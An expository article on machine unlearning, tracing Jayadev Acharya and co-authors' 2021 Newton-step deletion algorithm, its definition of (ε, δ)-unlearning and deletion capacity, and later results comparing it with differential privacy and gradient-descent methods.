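# Jayadev Acharya's work on machine unlearning algorithms

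## Jayadev Acharya and the problem of deleting data from a trained model

Jayadev Acharya is a learning theorist and information theorist in electrical and computer engineering at Cornell University. Some of his research is on machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen training points had never been in the training set. A company may need to do this if, for example, a user withdraws consent after the company has already trained on their data. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (2021), which Acharya wrote with Ayush Sekhari, Gautam Kamath and Ananda Theertha Suresh, studies how many points can provably be deleted from a model while it still performs well on new data. Sekhari is listed first and the other three alphabetically, so the order of those three doesn't indicate how they divided the work.

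Acharya studied electronics at IIT Kharagpur in India and earned his doctorate in 2014 at the University of California, San Diego, under the information theorist Alon Orlitsky. He was then a postdoc at MIT, hosted by the computer scientist Piotr Indyk, before moving to Cornell. The early papers listed on his old MIT page, *Jayadev Acharya*, are mostly about how much data a statistical task needs, such as how many samples it takes to estimate an entropy or to test whether two sources of data follow the same distribution. Suresh co-wrote many of them and Kamath co-wrote three, so most of the 2021 team had worked with Acharya before.

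His later work also considers other scarce resources. When he won a five-year grant from the US National Science Foundation for 2019 to 2024, the news site American Bazaar quoted his example of a phone app, which should "communicate as little as possible, leak little information about the user" and use little power. Acharya, Canonne and Tyagi (2018), in *Inference under Information Constraints I*, studied the statistical version of this problem, in which many players each hold a piece of data and can pass on only limited information about it. *Inference under Information Constraints III* (2021) deals with local privacy, where people randomize their own data before handing it over. *Jayadev Acharya*, a profile by the food-systems institute AIFS at UC Davis, lists samples, communication, privacy, memory and robustness as the resources whose relationships interest him, and names machine unlearning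 as a further interest. He appears to have made no public statement on AI risk, alignment or governance.

### Why deleting the record is not enough

A trained model is a list of numbers, called parameters, that the training procedure sets to fit all the training data at once. Deleting a row from the database afterwards does not change the parameters.

A very small model shows the problem. Suppose five employees earn 30, 40, 50, 60 and 120 thousand dollars, and the "model" is their mean, 60. The company erases the fifth employee's record at that employee's request. The stored mean is still 60, although the mean of the remaining salaries is 45. Worse, anyone who knows those four salaries can multiply 60 by five and subtract their total, 180, to recover the erased salary.

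Larger models mix their data in far more complicated ways, but the data can still leak. Sekhari and colleagues cite attacks by Shokri and colleagues (2017) and Carlini and colleagues (2019) as evidence that outsiders can extract user data from trained models.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act require companies to delete a user's data on request. In their 2021 paper, Sekhari and colleagues note that such rules leave it unclear whether this duty extends to models trained on that data. They cite a January 2021 case in which a California company with a photo storage app settled US Federal Trade Commission allegations that it had deceived users about facial recognition. By their account, the commission ordered the company to delete the data of users who had closed their accounts, along with the models and algorithms derived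 from that data. They call this a potential landmark and take it to suggest that organizations must retrain their models whenever users' data is deleted.

That reading overstates what the case established. The settlement binds one company, which was accused of deception, and an order to destroy a model differs from a standing duty to retrain one each time somebody leaves. The commission has since used the remedy again, and lawyers now call it algorithmic disgorgement. It remains a penalty for collecting or using data wrongly, and legal scholars were still debating its proper scope in 2026. The GDPR's right to erasure is broader, but its drafters did not foresee models from which a single record is so hard to remove. The law therefore supports unlearning, but less directly than the paper's introduction implies.

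### The vocabulary of the problem

To say what a good deletion method would be, one needs a few terms from learning theory.

A **loss function** f(w, z) measures how badly a model with parameters w does on a data point z. If the model is a single guess w and the loss is the squared error (w − z)², then guessing 60 when the truth is 50 gives a loss of 100.

**Training loss** is the average of f over the n points in the training set. **Test loss**, also called population risk, is the expected loss on a new point from the same source. Suppose a fair coin, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, lands heads seven times in ten flips. The guess that minimizes training loss is 0.7, with an average squared error of 0.21. On future flips, that guess has an expected squared error of 0.29, while the true mean, 0.5, has the lowest possible, 0.25. The difference of 0.04 is the **excess risk**, the gap between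 a model's test loss and the best achievable test loss. For squared error, it always equals the squared distance between the guess and the true mean, here 0.2².

A function is **convex** if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. The absolute value |w|, whose graph is a V shape, is convex. If an optimizer reaches a point on a convex function where no small step leads lower, it has found the minimum of the whole function. The loss of a deep neural network, as a function of its parameters, is generally not convex, which greatly affects how widely the 2021 results apply.

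**Strongly convex** functions also curve upward everywhere at least as fast as some fixed parabola. In symbols, with ∇f for the gradient (the vector of slopes) and a constant λ > 0,

f(w₁) ≥ f(w₂) + ⟨∇f(w₂), w₁ − w₂⟩ + (λ/2)‖w₁ − w₂‖².

The parabola w² satisfies this with λ = 2. The V shape fails, because its sides are straight.

A **Lipschitz** function has a maximum steepness L, so moving the parameters by some distance changes the loss by at most L times that distance. For |w|, L is 1. For squared error, L is 2 if the guess and the data both lie between 0 and 1. Without such limits, squared error keeps getting steeper and no L exists.

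Deletion is tractable because each point's loss is L-Lipschitz and λ-strongly convex. At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all n points sum to zero. Removing one point leaves a total gradient equal in size to that point's gradient, which is at most L. The combined loss of the remaining n − 1 points has curvature of at least λ(n − 1), so the minimum moves by no more than L/(λ(n − 1)). When n is large, the retrained model is therefore very close to the old one, and the remaining problem is to locate it.

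Finding it requires the **Hessian**, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For the loss w₁² + 3w₂², the Hessian has 2 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so an equal push moves the minimum three times as far in the first direction as in the second. A model with d parameters has a d-by-d Hessian, so a thousand parameters give a matrix with a million entries, and a million parameters give one with a trillion entries.

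**Differential privacy**, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a guarantee that an algorithm's output distribution barely changes when one person's data changes. A randomized algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one person's record and for any set W of possible outputs,

Pr(A(S) ∈ W) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(S′) ∈ W) + δ.

Small ε and δ mean strong privacy. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an outcome that has a 10% chance without someone's record has at most about an 11% chance with it. A hospital can get this guarantee for a patient count by adding suitable random noise before publishing it. The noise hides whether any one patient is in the total, but it also makes the count less accurate.

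### Unlearning before 2021

The obvious remedy is to retrain the model from scratch on the remaining data. This removes the deleted points completely, so researchers use it as the standard for judging other methods. But Sekhari and colleagues estimated that, as of 2021, training a modern model could take weeks of computing and cost millions in resources, and even rereading a large dataset takes time. A company that plans to retrain must also keep everyone's raw data indefinitely, which privacy rules may forbid.

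To avoid the wait, the company can use checkpoints, which are backup models trained in advance, each without certain data points. It swaps one in when a deletion request arrives. But covering every possible single deletion from a million records requires a million models, and covering every possible pair requires about 500 billion.

Cao and Yang, who introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015, looked for problems where an algorithm can compute the retrained answer directly. The mean is the simplest example. To delete the 120 from the salary example, an algorithm can subtract its share from the stored mean and rescale, which gives (5/4) × (60 − 120/5) = 45. This is the same answer retraining would give, computed without using the other four records. This kind of unlearning is exact, but according to Sekhari and colleagues, the 2015 methods work only on very structured problems.

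Bourtoule and colleagues instead changed the training, splitting the data into shards, training one model on each, and combining the models' answers by a vote or an average. Deleting a record then means retraining only the model whose shard contained it, and saved checkpoints within each shard shorten that retraining. With a million records split evenly into twenty shards, one deletion requires retraining on at most 50,000 of them. But each model learns from less data, which can hurt accuracy, and the checkpoints take up storage. The benefit also shrinks as requests accumulate, since twenty deletions in twenty different shards require retraining all twenty models. Sekhari and colleagues also object on theoretical grounds that the scheme comes with no bound on the resulting model's error, and that its standard of deletion is weak because it requires only that the final model *could* have arisen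 without the deleted data.

In 2019, Ginart and colleagues gave up exactness in return for speed. Their probabilistic definition requires the distribution of models after a deletion to be close, roughly in the sense of differential privacy, to the distribution that retraining would produce. Several faster algorithms followed. But Sekhari and colleagues point out that the definition compares the unlearned model with the direct output of the learning algorithm, so the learning algorithm itself has to be random. Every user then gets a slightly worse model, even if nobody asks for a deletion.

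Certified data removal, which Guo and colleagues published in 2020, came closest to what the 2021 team wanted. "Certified" means that a proof bounds the distance from retraining, where other methods rely on an empirical test. The method applies to linear and logistic regression. It takes a Newton step, which uses the gradient and the Hessian to approximate the loss on the remaining data by a parabola, then moves to its minimum. This gives the retrained model exactly for squared error, because the loss is already a parabola. For logistic regression the result is close to the retrained model, and random noise masks the difference. Sekhari and colleagues use a similar step, but object that Guo's version needs the entire training set at the moment of deletion, requires a randomized learning algorithm, and is proven only to leave the gradient of the training loss small.

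The last of these reflects the larger gap they saw. Earlier theory, including Guo's, measured success by training loss on the remaining data, but a model can minimize that loss and still get worse at predicting new data. In the coin example, if 500 of a thousand flips are heads, the best guess for the probability of heads is 0.5. If 200 people then withdraw their flips, all of them heads, the subtraction formula correctly returns 300/800, or 0.375, which is the best possible fit to the remaining flips. But as a prediction of the next flip, it has an excess risk of about 0.016, which is above the 2021 paper's limit of 0.01. Judged by training loss alone, deletion could continue until only one flip was left.

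The error arises because the 200 people who withdrew were not a random subset. The unlearning method did not cause it, since retraining from scratch would also return 0.375. If the 200 had withdrawn at random, the remaining flips would still be a fair, if smaller, sample, and the guess would hardly have moved. Sekhari and colleagues assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks the deletions. That is pessimistic for most services but not absurd, because people who ask a company to erase their data may well differ from those who don't.

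Researchers had also paid little attention to how much data a company must store to make deletion possible, focusing instead on the computing time a deletion takes. Sekhari and colleagues wanted a procedure that needs only the trained model, the points to delete, and a summary of the training set whose size does not grow with the number of training points. When the model is the mean of the data, the summary is just the number of records. For a general convex loss, the retrained model has no such simple formula, so a procedure without access to the remaining data can only approximate that model.

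## The 2021 definition of unlearning and the algorithm that meets it

A procedure that can only approximate the retrained model needs a standard for how close the approximation must be. Sekhari and colleagues based theirs on differential privacy. Roughly, it requires that nobody who looks at the model after a deletion can tell whether the deleted points were ever used.

### Comparing two histories

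A learning algorithm A takes the training set S of n points and returns a model A(S) and statistics T(S), a summary that the company keeps for later deletions. The company can then discard the training set. When a deletion request arrives, an unlearning algorithm Ā computes a new model from A(S), T(S) and the delete set U, which contains at most m points. The people asking for deletion supply those points again with the request. The paper's title, *Remember What You Want to Forget*, refers to this paradox of using information to delete it.

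The pair of algorithms achieves **(ε, δ)-unlearning** if, for every S, every such U and every set W of possible models,

Pr(Ā(U, A(S), T(S)) ∈ W) ≤ e^ε · Pr(Ā(∅, A(S∖U), T(S∖U)) ∈ W) + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. Here S∖U is the training set without U, and ∅ is an empty request. On the left, the company trains on everything and then deletes U. On the right, it never had U, trains on the rest, and then runs the unlearning algorithm with nothing to delete. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, any test on the final model that comes out positive half the time under one history does so at most about 55% of the time under the other.

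The 2019 definition of Ginart and colleagues forced the learning algorithm to be random. Running the unlearning algorithm Ā on an empty request fixes this. Both sides of the comparison are now outputs of Ā, so all the randomness can go into Ā, and the original model stays noise-free until somebody asks for a deletion. The older comparison is still available as a special case, in which Ā adds noise to the trained model whenever the request is empty.

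*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) treats this as the standard definition but points out that it assumes a worst-case attacker who knows every point except the deleted ones, even points the algorithm never stored. The definition is lenient in another respect, because it protects only the model produced by the deletion. In the example of the five salaries, removing the fifth salary from the stored mean gives exactly 45, so ε and δ are both zero. But anyone who also saw the old mean of 60 can compute 5 × 60 − 4 × 45 and get the deleted salary, 120. The definition doesn't cover the stored statistics either, so a company that leaves them unchanged still holds information about the people whose data it deleted.

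### How many points can be deleted

An algorithm that always returns the same model, whatever the data, unlearns perfectly and is useless. Sekhari and colleagues therefore pair the definition with a measure of accuracy. The **deletion capacity** of A and Ā is the largest m for which

E[ max F(Ā(U, A(S), T(S))) − F* ] ≤ 0.01,

where F is the test loss, F* is its lowest achievable value, and the maximum runs over all delete sets U of at most m points. Because the maximum is inside the expectation, the imagined adversary sees the actual training set before choosing what to delete. The 0.01 is arbitrary. Without deletions, the number of training points needed to reach it does not depend on the number of parameters d, for the losses the paper considers. If capacity falls as d grows, unlearning is responsible.

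One of the four authors has since criticized this measure. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, note that it ignores how accurate the model is when the deletion request is empty. They construct an algorithm that exploits this gap by returning a deliberately noisy model whenever the request is empty. When ε is large, that noise lets the algorithm answer a real deletion with a model close to the old one, which still reflects the deleted points, and yet satisfy the definition of unlearning. They consider this contrary to the spirit of unlearning and would require accuracy in both cases. The 2021 algorithm doesn't use this trick, but the 2021 paper's definition of capacity would permit it.

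In the earlier coin-flip example, if half of n flips are heads and an adversary deletes m of the heads, the mean falls from 1/2 to (n/2 − m)/(n − m), a shift of m/(2(n − m)). The excess risk is the square of that shift, so it reaches the limit of 0.01 when the shift is 0.1. The adversary can cause that shift by deleting one sixth of the flips, however large n is.

No algorithm can avoid the problem entirely. By Theorem 1 of the paper, for ε = 1 and δ ≤ 0.005, there is a strongly convex, Lipschitz loss for which every pair of learning and unlearning algorithms has a capacity of at most cn, with c below 1, even if the unlearning algorithm has access to all the retained data. The proof uses two sources of data and an adversary who deletes the points that distinguish them.

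A simple version of the argument uses two sources, one that always produces 0 and one that is a fair coin. Suppose the adversary may delete 60% of a large sample. It removes every 1 from the coin's flips, plus enough 0s to reach 60%, and it removes 60% of the 0s from the other sample. Both samples now consist of the same number of 0s, so the unlearning algorithm has to behave almost identically in the two cases, although the right answer is 0.5 for the coin and 0 for the other source. The squared errors of any single guess add up to at least 0.125. Even with the difference in behavior that ε = 1 and δ = 0.005 allow, the expected excess risk for one of the sources is about 0.02, twice the limit.

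The paper's own proof uses two overlapping uniform distributions, but its constants are slightly too loose. At ε = 1, its last inequality gives a lower bound of at most about 0.0115 on the combined error, so the error on each source could still be 0.01 or less. The coin version fixes this, so the theorem is still true.

### The algorithm

The main algorithm applies when each point's loss is L-Lipschitz, λ-strongly convex and M-Hessian-Lipschitz. The last condition means that the Hessian changes by at most M times the distance the parameters move. For squared error the Hessian is constant, so M = 0. Neural networks generally don't meet these conditions.

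Even for simple models, the conditions conflict unless the parameters stay in a bounded region, because a strongly convex function keeps getting steeper away from its minimum. Regehr and colleagues state this restriction explicitly. The derivation below also requires the minimum to lie inside the region rather than on its edge, so that the gradient there is zero.

Training consists of finding the minimum ŵ of the training loss and storing the Hessian H at that point, averaged over all n training points. When a request arrives, the unlearning algorithm does three things:

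1. It subtracts the deleted points' curvature from the stored Hessian, which leaves the Hessian of the retained data: Ĥ = (nH − Σ∇²f(ŵ, z))/(n − m).
2. It takes one Newton step: w̄ = ŵ + (1/(n − m)) Ĥ⁻¹ Σ∇f(ŵ, z).
3. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of w̄ and returns the result.

Both sums run over the points in U. This is enough because all n gradients sum to zero at ŵ, so the sum of the retained points' gradients is minus the sum of the deleted points' gradients. The algorithm can therefore take exactly the Newton step it would compute from the retained data, without reading any of that data.

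For example, suppose the loss is squared error and the data points are 0, 2, 4 and 6. The minimum is at their mean, 3, and every point's Hessian is 2. To delete the 6, the algorithm first computes Ĥ = (4 × 2 − 2)/3 = 2. The deleted point's gradient at 3 is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6, so the new parameter is 3 + (1/3) × (1/2) × (−6) = 2, exactly the mean of 0, 2 and 4. Since M = 0, σ is also zero and the algorithm adds no noise.

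### Why one step is nearly enough

For other losses, the Newton step's result differs slightly from the retrained model ŵ′, and Lemma 3 of the paper bounds the difference.

The first, already seen for a single deletion, is that the minimum can't move far. With m deletions, the missing gradients add up to at most mL, against a remaining curvature of at least λ(n − m). The move is therefore at most mL/(λ(n − m)), and if m is no more than n/2, this gives the paper's bound:

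‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖ ≤ 2mL/(λn).

The other fact concerns Taylor's theorem. A Newton step treats the gradient of the retained loss as a straight-line function of the parameters. Over a move of length r, the true gradient departs from that line by at most Mr²/2. Dividing by the curvature, which is at least λ, turns this error in the gradient into an error in position:

‖ŵ′ − w̄‖ ≤ (M/2λ)‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖² ≤ 2ML²m²/(λ³n²).

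So the distance to the retrained model shrinks from order m/n to order (m/n)². For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 coin flips are heads, and we fit the log-odds of heads with logistic loss, so ŵ = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. After the deletion of 10 heads, retraining gives ln 3.95, and the Newton step differs from that by about 0.00005. After the deletion of 100 heads, ten times as many, the error is about 0.0054, roughly a hundred times larger.

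### Hiding what remains

The leftover error could still reveal that a deletion took place, so the noise has to cover it. Call the bound on the error γ = 2ML²m²/(λ³n²). The algorithm sets

σ = (γ/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

This is the standard formula for Gaussian noise in differential privacy. Two Gaussian distributions of this width satisfy the inequality in the definition if their centers are at most γ apart.

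The proof requires equal noise under both histories, so m has to be a budget that the company fixes in advance. If m were the number of points in the current request, an empty request would get no noise, and an observer could easily tell a single fixed model from a noisy one. A company with a budget of 1,000 therefore adds noise for 1,000 deletions even when only three people ask. The n in the formula must also stay the same in both cases, although one history has fewer training points.

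As an example, take a case with a million training points, that budget of 1,000, L = M = λ = ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Here γ is 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the noise is about 1.06 × 10⁻⁵ per coordinate. If the noise had to hide the whole move from ŵ to ŵ′, which may be as long as 0.002, it would have to be a thousand times larger, about 1.06 × 10⁻² per coordinate.

These constants favor the algorithm. Because γ has λ³ in its denominator, reducing λ to 0.01 multiplies γ by a million, to 2. The bound on the whole move rises only to 0.2, so hiding the Newton step's error would take ten times as much noise as hiding the entire move. In general, the Newton step reduces the noise needed only if m/n is below λ²/(ML). With λ = 0.01 and the other constants unchanged, the limit is fewer than 100 deletions per million points.

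### How accurate the result is

Theorem 3 bounds the damage to test loss. Before any deletion, the expected excess risk is at most 4L²/(λn). Afterwards, the Newton step has moved the model by at most mL/(λ(n − m)) and the noise has moved it by about √d · σ. Each unit of movement adds at most L to the test loss, so the excess risk is of order

√d · M L³ m² √ln(1/δ) / (λ³ n² ε) + L² m/(λn).

In the example with λ = 1, each kind of movement adds about 0.001 to the bound for a model with 10,000 parameters. The total of about 0.002 is a fifth of the permitted 0.01. The bound would reach that limit at roughly 720,000 parameters.

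Solving for m gives a deletion capacity of at least c · n√ε/(d log(1/δ))^(1/4), where c depends on L, M and λ. Multiplying the number of parameters, d, by 16 halves this capacity, but would quarter the capacity for differential privacy.

Regehr and colleagues later showed a tighter bound for the same algorithm. The test loss is almost flat near its minimum, so moving the parameters a small distance raises the loss in proportion to the square of that distance. Leaving out constants, their bound is 1/n + (m/n)² plus a noise term of d·m⁴ log(1/δ)/(ε²n⁴). For the 10,000-parameter example, if the curvature is also at most about 1, this gives an excess risk well under one ten-thousandth. The bound for retraining from scratch is also 1/n + (m/n)², so the two bounds differ only by the noise term. The improvement matters most when a company wants very low risk. At a fixed limit such as 0.01, the largest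 m that the new bound allows depends on d in the same way as before.

### Storage and time

The stored Hessian takes d² numbers, and neither storage nor deletion time grows with n. But the 720,000-parameter model above would need about 518 billion entries, or roughly two terabytes at four bytes each. Sekhari and colleagues put the time for a deletion at order md² + d^ω, where d^ω is the time to invert the Hessian and ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. In 2021 they could say only that ω lay between 2 and 2.38. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI published a method in October 2026 that lowers the upper limit to 9/4, and that other researchers have since re-proved the result. Shpilka (2026) explains the method in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Maier points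 out that an exponent of 9/4 wouldn't change practical computing, where inverting a general matrix usually takes time of order d³.

The algorithm also isn't always faster than retraining. In the published version, Sekhari and colleagues say that retraining by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model from a few points at a time, reaches the same test loss sooner once m⁵d² exceeds λ⁴n²ε. Ignoring constants, for a million training points (n), 100 parameters (d) and λ = ε = 1, that happens after about 40 deletions (m). They still expect the algorithm to save time when n is far larger than d. The more dependable benefit is that the company doesn't have to keep everyone's data.

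### Losses that are only convex

Many convex losses aren't strongly convex. For these, the algorithm adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to each point's loss and then proceeds as before. The penalty makes the loss strongly convex and leaves M unchanged, because the penalty's Hessian is constant. It also pulls the parameters towards zero, which can raise the test loss by up to λB²/2 if the best model has length at most B. A small λ keeps this increase small but makes the noise much larger.

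The best value of λ depends on m, and the company has to choose it when it trains the model. If the company plans for no deletions, the guaranteed excess risk is of order BL/√n. Planning for m deletions raises it to at least the order of BL√(m/n), which for 1,000 deletions is about 32 times higher. The original model still contains no noise, but its users get this weaker guarantee even if no deletions ever happen. The deletion capacity has the same form as in the strongly convex case.

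### More than one request

The 2021 algorithm handles a single batch of deletions. After the first batch, the model is no longer at the minimum of the retained loss, so the gradients no longer sum to zero and the next Newton step can't be computed from the deleted points alone. A company could treat all requests so far as one batch by keeping the original ŵ and a running total of the deleted gradients, but it would then be keeping a model trained on the data it had promised to delete.

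Unlearning is also harder for models with many parameters. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of training points, one Newton step is not enough, but two are reliable for a few deletions. In *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) study a long series of single deletions in that setting, for a class of regularized linear models. They find that one step per deletion is enough if the company may keep an unpublished, noise-free copy of the current model and the guarantee covers each published model separately. Two steps are needed if the guarantee must cover the whole sequence of published models or if the company may keep only the noisy published version, and three are needed if both restrictions apply.

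Shang and colleagues also avoid inverting the Hessian. They approximate the Newton step with the conjugate gradient method, which repeatedly multiplies the Hessian by a vector without writing out the full matrix. But their procedure needs the retained training data at every deletion.

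## Why unlearning can delete more points than differential privacy

The 2021 algorithm needs the deleted points and a stored Hessian. A company could avoid needing either by training its model with differential privacy. If the model barely depends on any m people's data, it already behaves as if those people had never taken part, so the company can fulfill their deletion requests without changing the model. Sekhari and colleagues prove that this works but allows far fewer deletions than their algorithm.

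### Deletion as a by-product of privacy

Differential privacy normally covers one person at a time. If a company trains with privacy level ε₀ per person, then, ignoring δ, removing one person changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε₀. Removing m people one after another changes it by a factor of at most e^(mε₀). To cover groups of m at level ε, the company has to set ε₀ = ε/m. For ε = 1 and 1,000 deletions, ε₀ is 0.001.

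When the learning algorithm A is differentially private for groups of m points, the unlearning algorithm returns the trained model unchanged whatever the deletion request, and the company stores no statistics. In this case, (ε, δ)-unlearning requires only that A(S) and A(S∖U) be nearly indistinguishable, which is exactly what differential privacy for groups of m guarantees.

Lemma 1 of the 2021 paper uses a version of stochastic gradient descent that adds noise during training, which increases the error. Its excess risk is at most of order 1/√n + √(d log(1/δ))/(ε₀n), leaving out constants that depend on the loss. The second term comes from the noise, and it includes √d because noise of a given size in each of d coordinates makes a vector √d times as long. With ε₀ = ε/m, this term becomes m√(d log(1/δ))/(εn). Keeping it below 0.01 gives a deletion capacity of order nε/√(d log(1/δ)), or about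 nε/√d without the logarithm.

Lemma 2, from earlier work by Bassily and colleagues, shows that a method that ignores U cannot avoid the dependence on √d. For some strongly convex, Lipschitz loss, no such method can unlearn even one point if n is at most c√d/ε. With 10,000 parameters and ε = 1, this rules out deletion for training sets of up to about 100 points, ignoring constants.

By Theorem 2, the Newton-step algorithm has a capacity of at least c · n√ε/(d log(1/δ))^(1/4). The length of the noise is about √d/ε times the difference it must hide. That difference is of order m/n for differential privacy but only (m/n)² after a Newton step. For a fixed noise length, m is therefore proportional to nε/√d for differential privacy and to n√ε/d^(1/4) for the Newton step.

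For a model with 10,000 parameters, √d is 100 and d^(1/4) is 10. Ignoring constants, at ε = 1 differential privacy allows n/100 deletions and the Newton step allows n/10. At ε = 0.01, the figures are n/10,000 and n/100.

### What the comparison measures

Lemma 2 is too weak for this comparison because it rules out deletion in small training sets but sets no limit for a company with a million records. In *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, Huang and Canonne (2023) show that if the permitted excess risk is α, the capacity for convex losses is of order nεα/√(d log(1/δ)). No method based on differential privacy can exceed this order for every convex loss. For strongly convex losses, √α replaces α.

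For training loss, we can show that the minimum dataset size scales with m by copying data. Suppose a method can hide changes to any m of n points. If we copy each point in a dataset of n/m points m times and run the method on the copies, changing one original point changes m copies. The method hides that change, so the whole procedure is differentially private for the small dataset. Private learning with error α is known to require at least about √(d log(1/δ))/(εα) points, so n must be at least about m times that number.

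In Huang and Canonne's hard case, each data point x is a vector of length one, the model w is a vector of length at most one, and the loss is −⟨w, x⟩, so the best model points in the direction of the average. A method that ignores U incurs the full √d penalty. But a company that keeps the sum of its data can subtract the deleted points and rescale the result to length one. This gives exactly the retrained model without adding noise, and its accuracy doesn't depend on d. On this loss, the advantage of unlearning is larger than Theorem 2 guarantees.

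The same example shows that Huang and Canonne state their result too broadly. They apply the limit to every method without stored statistics, even one that uses U. But the learning algorithm could return the average of the data, and the unlearning algorithm could subtract U from it and rescale. This requires storing only the number of points, and it beats their limit when d is large. Their proof covers only methods that ignore U, which is how Regehr and colleagues describe the result. The result therefore separates methods that use both U and stored statistics from methods that use neither, and it doesn't establish how much each contributes.

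Differential privacy also has benefits that deletion capacity doesn't measure. It protects everyone in the training set, including people who never ask for deletion. The model stays the same after a request, so nobody can compare two versions, as in the example of the five salaries. Requests can arrive in any order, provided they total no more than m. Huang and Canonne stress that these deletions require nothing more from a company only if it has already accepted the less accurate model that comes with privacy.

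They also warn that stored statistics could leak in a data breach. Leaked Hessians can reveal a deleted person's features. In linear regression with squared error, a record with features x contributes 2xxᵀ to the total Hessian, so anyone who obtains the totals from before and after a single deletion can subtract them to recover that contribution. If the difference has 18 and 50 on its diagonal and 30 elsewhere, the deleted person's features were 3 and 5, or −3 and −5. A company that keeps a Hessian therefore has to protect it like personal data.

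### A capacity that does not fall with dimension

Sekhari and colleagues left open whether capacity has to fall with d. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) found in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* that it does not have to. They achieve a capacity of order n√α, which is a constant fraction of the data at any fixed risk.

Their algorithm starts from the old model and runs gradient descent on the retained data until it is very close to the retrained model. It then adds Gaussian noise with variance α/(2βd) to each of the d coordinates, where β is the largest curvature of the loss. The expected squared length of the noise is therefore α/(2β) for any d. Because the noise in each coordinate shrinks as d grows, gradient descent has to come closer to the retrained model for the noise to hide the remaining error. But each step shrinks the error by a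 constant factor, so the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of d. A larger model therefore needs more computing time instead of losing accuracy. The 2021 algorithm can't use extra computing time this way, because it can't take further steps without the retained data.

The result assumes that each point's loss is strongly convex with bounded curvature, and that it is Lipschitz apart from a penalty shared by all points. It also requires n to be at least of order 1/α. Most importantly, the company has to store all the data that it hasn't deleted. Allouah and colleagues say their method needs memory of order d, but that doesn't include the dataset.

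Regehr and colleagues found a mistake in the original proof, which assumed that the gradient of the test loss is zero at the model that minimizes the training loss. In general, only the gradient of the training loss is zero there. Their corrected proof gives the same capacity, and Allouah and colleagues have since published their own correction.

The table below compares the three approaches for strongly convex losses. The last column assumes a million training points, 10,000 parameters, ε = 1 and α = 0.01, and omits logarithmic and constant factors. The Newton-step row uses Regehr and colleagues' tighter analysis.

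| Method | Used at deletion | Capacity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Nothing | nε√(α/d) | 1,000 |
| One Newton step | Deleted points and Hessian | n√ε(α/d)^(1/4), up to n√α | 32,000 |
| Gradient descent from the old model | All retained data | n√α | 100,000 |

Regehr and colleagues prove that retraining from scratch also has a capacity of order n√α, and gradient descent from the old model saves only a logarithmic factor in time. So Allouah and colleagues settled the question for companies that keep all their data. It is still unknown whether a dimension-free capacity is possible in general with storage that doesn't grow with n, which was the goal of the 2021 paper.

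These capacities also assume that the deleted points came from the same source as the future data. If deleted points can be anything, and the loss isn't Lipschitz, a single outlier can make the trained model a bad starting point for unlearning. One salary mistyped as a billion moves the mean of a thousand salaries by about a million, and gradient descent from there can take longer than retraining from scratch. Allouah and colleagues propose training with trimmed gradients, which ignore the largest and smallest values in each coordinate. In their linear regression test with 1,000 points, unlearning could take ten times as long without trimming.

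### The best possible accuracy

Regehr and colleagues then asked how accurate any unlearning method can be, even with unlimited storage and time. For strongly convex losses with bounded curvature, they find that the lowest achievable excess risk is of order

1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

The upper and lower bounds match up to the condition number, the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. For estimating a mean inside a ball of radius one, they match up to constants. The 1/n term is the error from having limited data, and the other term is the error added by deletion. For 10,000 parameters and ε = 1, the exponential factor in the deletion term is 0.9998. Retraining from scratch, whose risk is of order 1/n + (m/n)², is therefore essentially optimal unless ε is at least comparable to d.

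The lower bound uses datasets that consist mostly of zeros, with a small share of points at some other location v. An adversary can almost always delete every nonzero point, which leaves the same data for every v. The unlearned model must therefore have nearly the same distribution for every v, although the right answer depends on v. In d dimensions there are exponentially many well-separated choices of v, and no single distribution can put much probability near each of them. Allowing δ as large as 1/5 doesn't help, whereas in differential privacy a positive δ often improves accuracy considerably.

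A larger ε helps, but in a way that has little to do with deletion. With d = 2 and ε = 8, the exponential factor cuts the accuracy lost to deletion to about a fiftieth. But at that ε, an outcome can be almost 3,000 times as likely under one history as under the other. The algorithm that reaches this accuracy usually returns a model close to the original, as does the algorithm built to exploit the 2021 definition of capacity.

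### When the number of parameters grows with the data

The formulas above hold the loss's constants fixed as d grows, which is often unrealistic. A record with d features of ordinary size has a length of about √d, and in logistic regression the Lipschitz constant L grows with that length. The deletion capacity can therefore fall faster in practice than the 1/d^(1/4) rate in the formulas suggests.

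*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* found that when n and d grow in proportion, a single Newton step is insufficient even for one deletion. But *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) found that in the same setting, one step followed by Gaussian noise is enough for both privacy and accuracy.

The two papers use different guarantees. The Gaussian guarantee requires the two histories to be at least as hard to tell apart as two normal distributions whose centers are a set distance apart. The type of noise probably explains much of the disagreement. In Regehr and colleagues' analysis of the Newton step, a guarantee with δ = 0 requires noise whose length grows with the number of parameters, d, while the length of Gaussian noise grows with √d. With 10,000 parameters, the difference is a factor of 100, so a guarantee that permits Gaussian noise can allow a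 much larger error from the Newton step.

Shang and colleagues prove that the two or three steps their stricter guarantees require can't be reduced in the worst case for long series of single deletions. Once the deletions make up a fixed fraction of the training set, at least one of them almost certainly needs the full number of steps.

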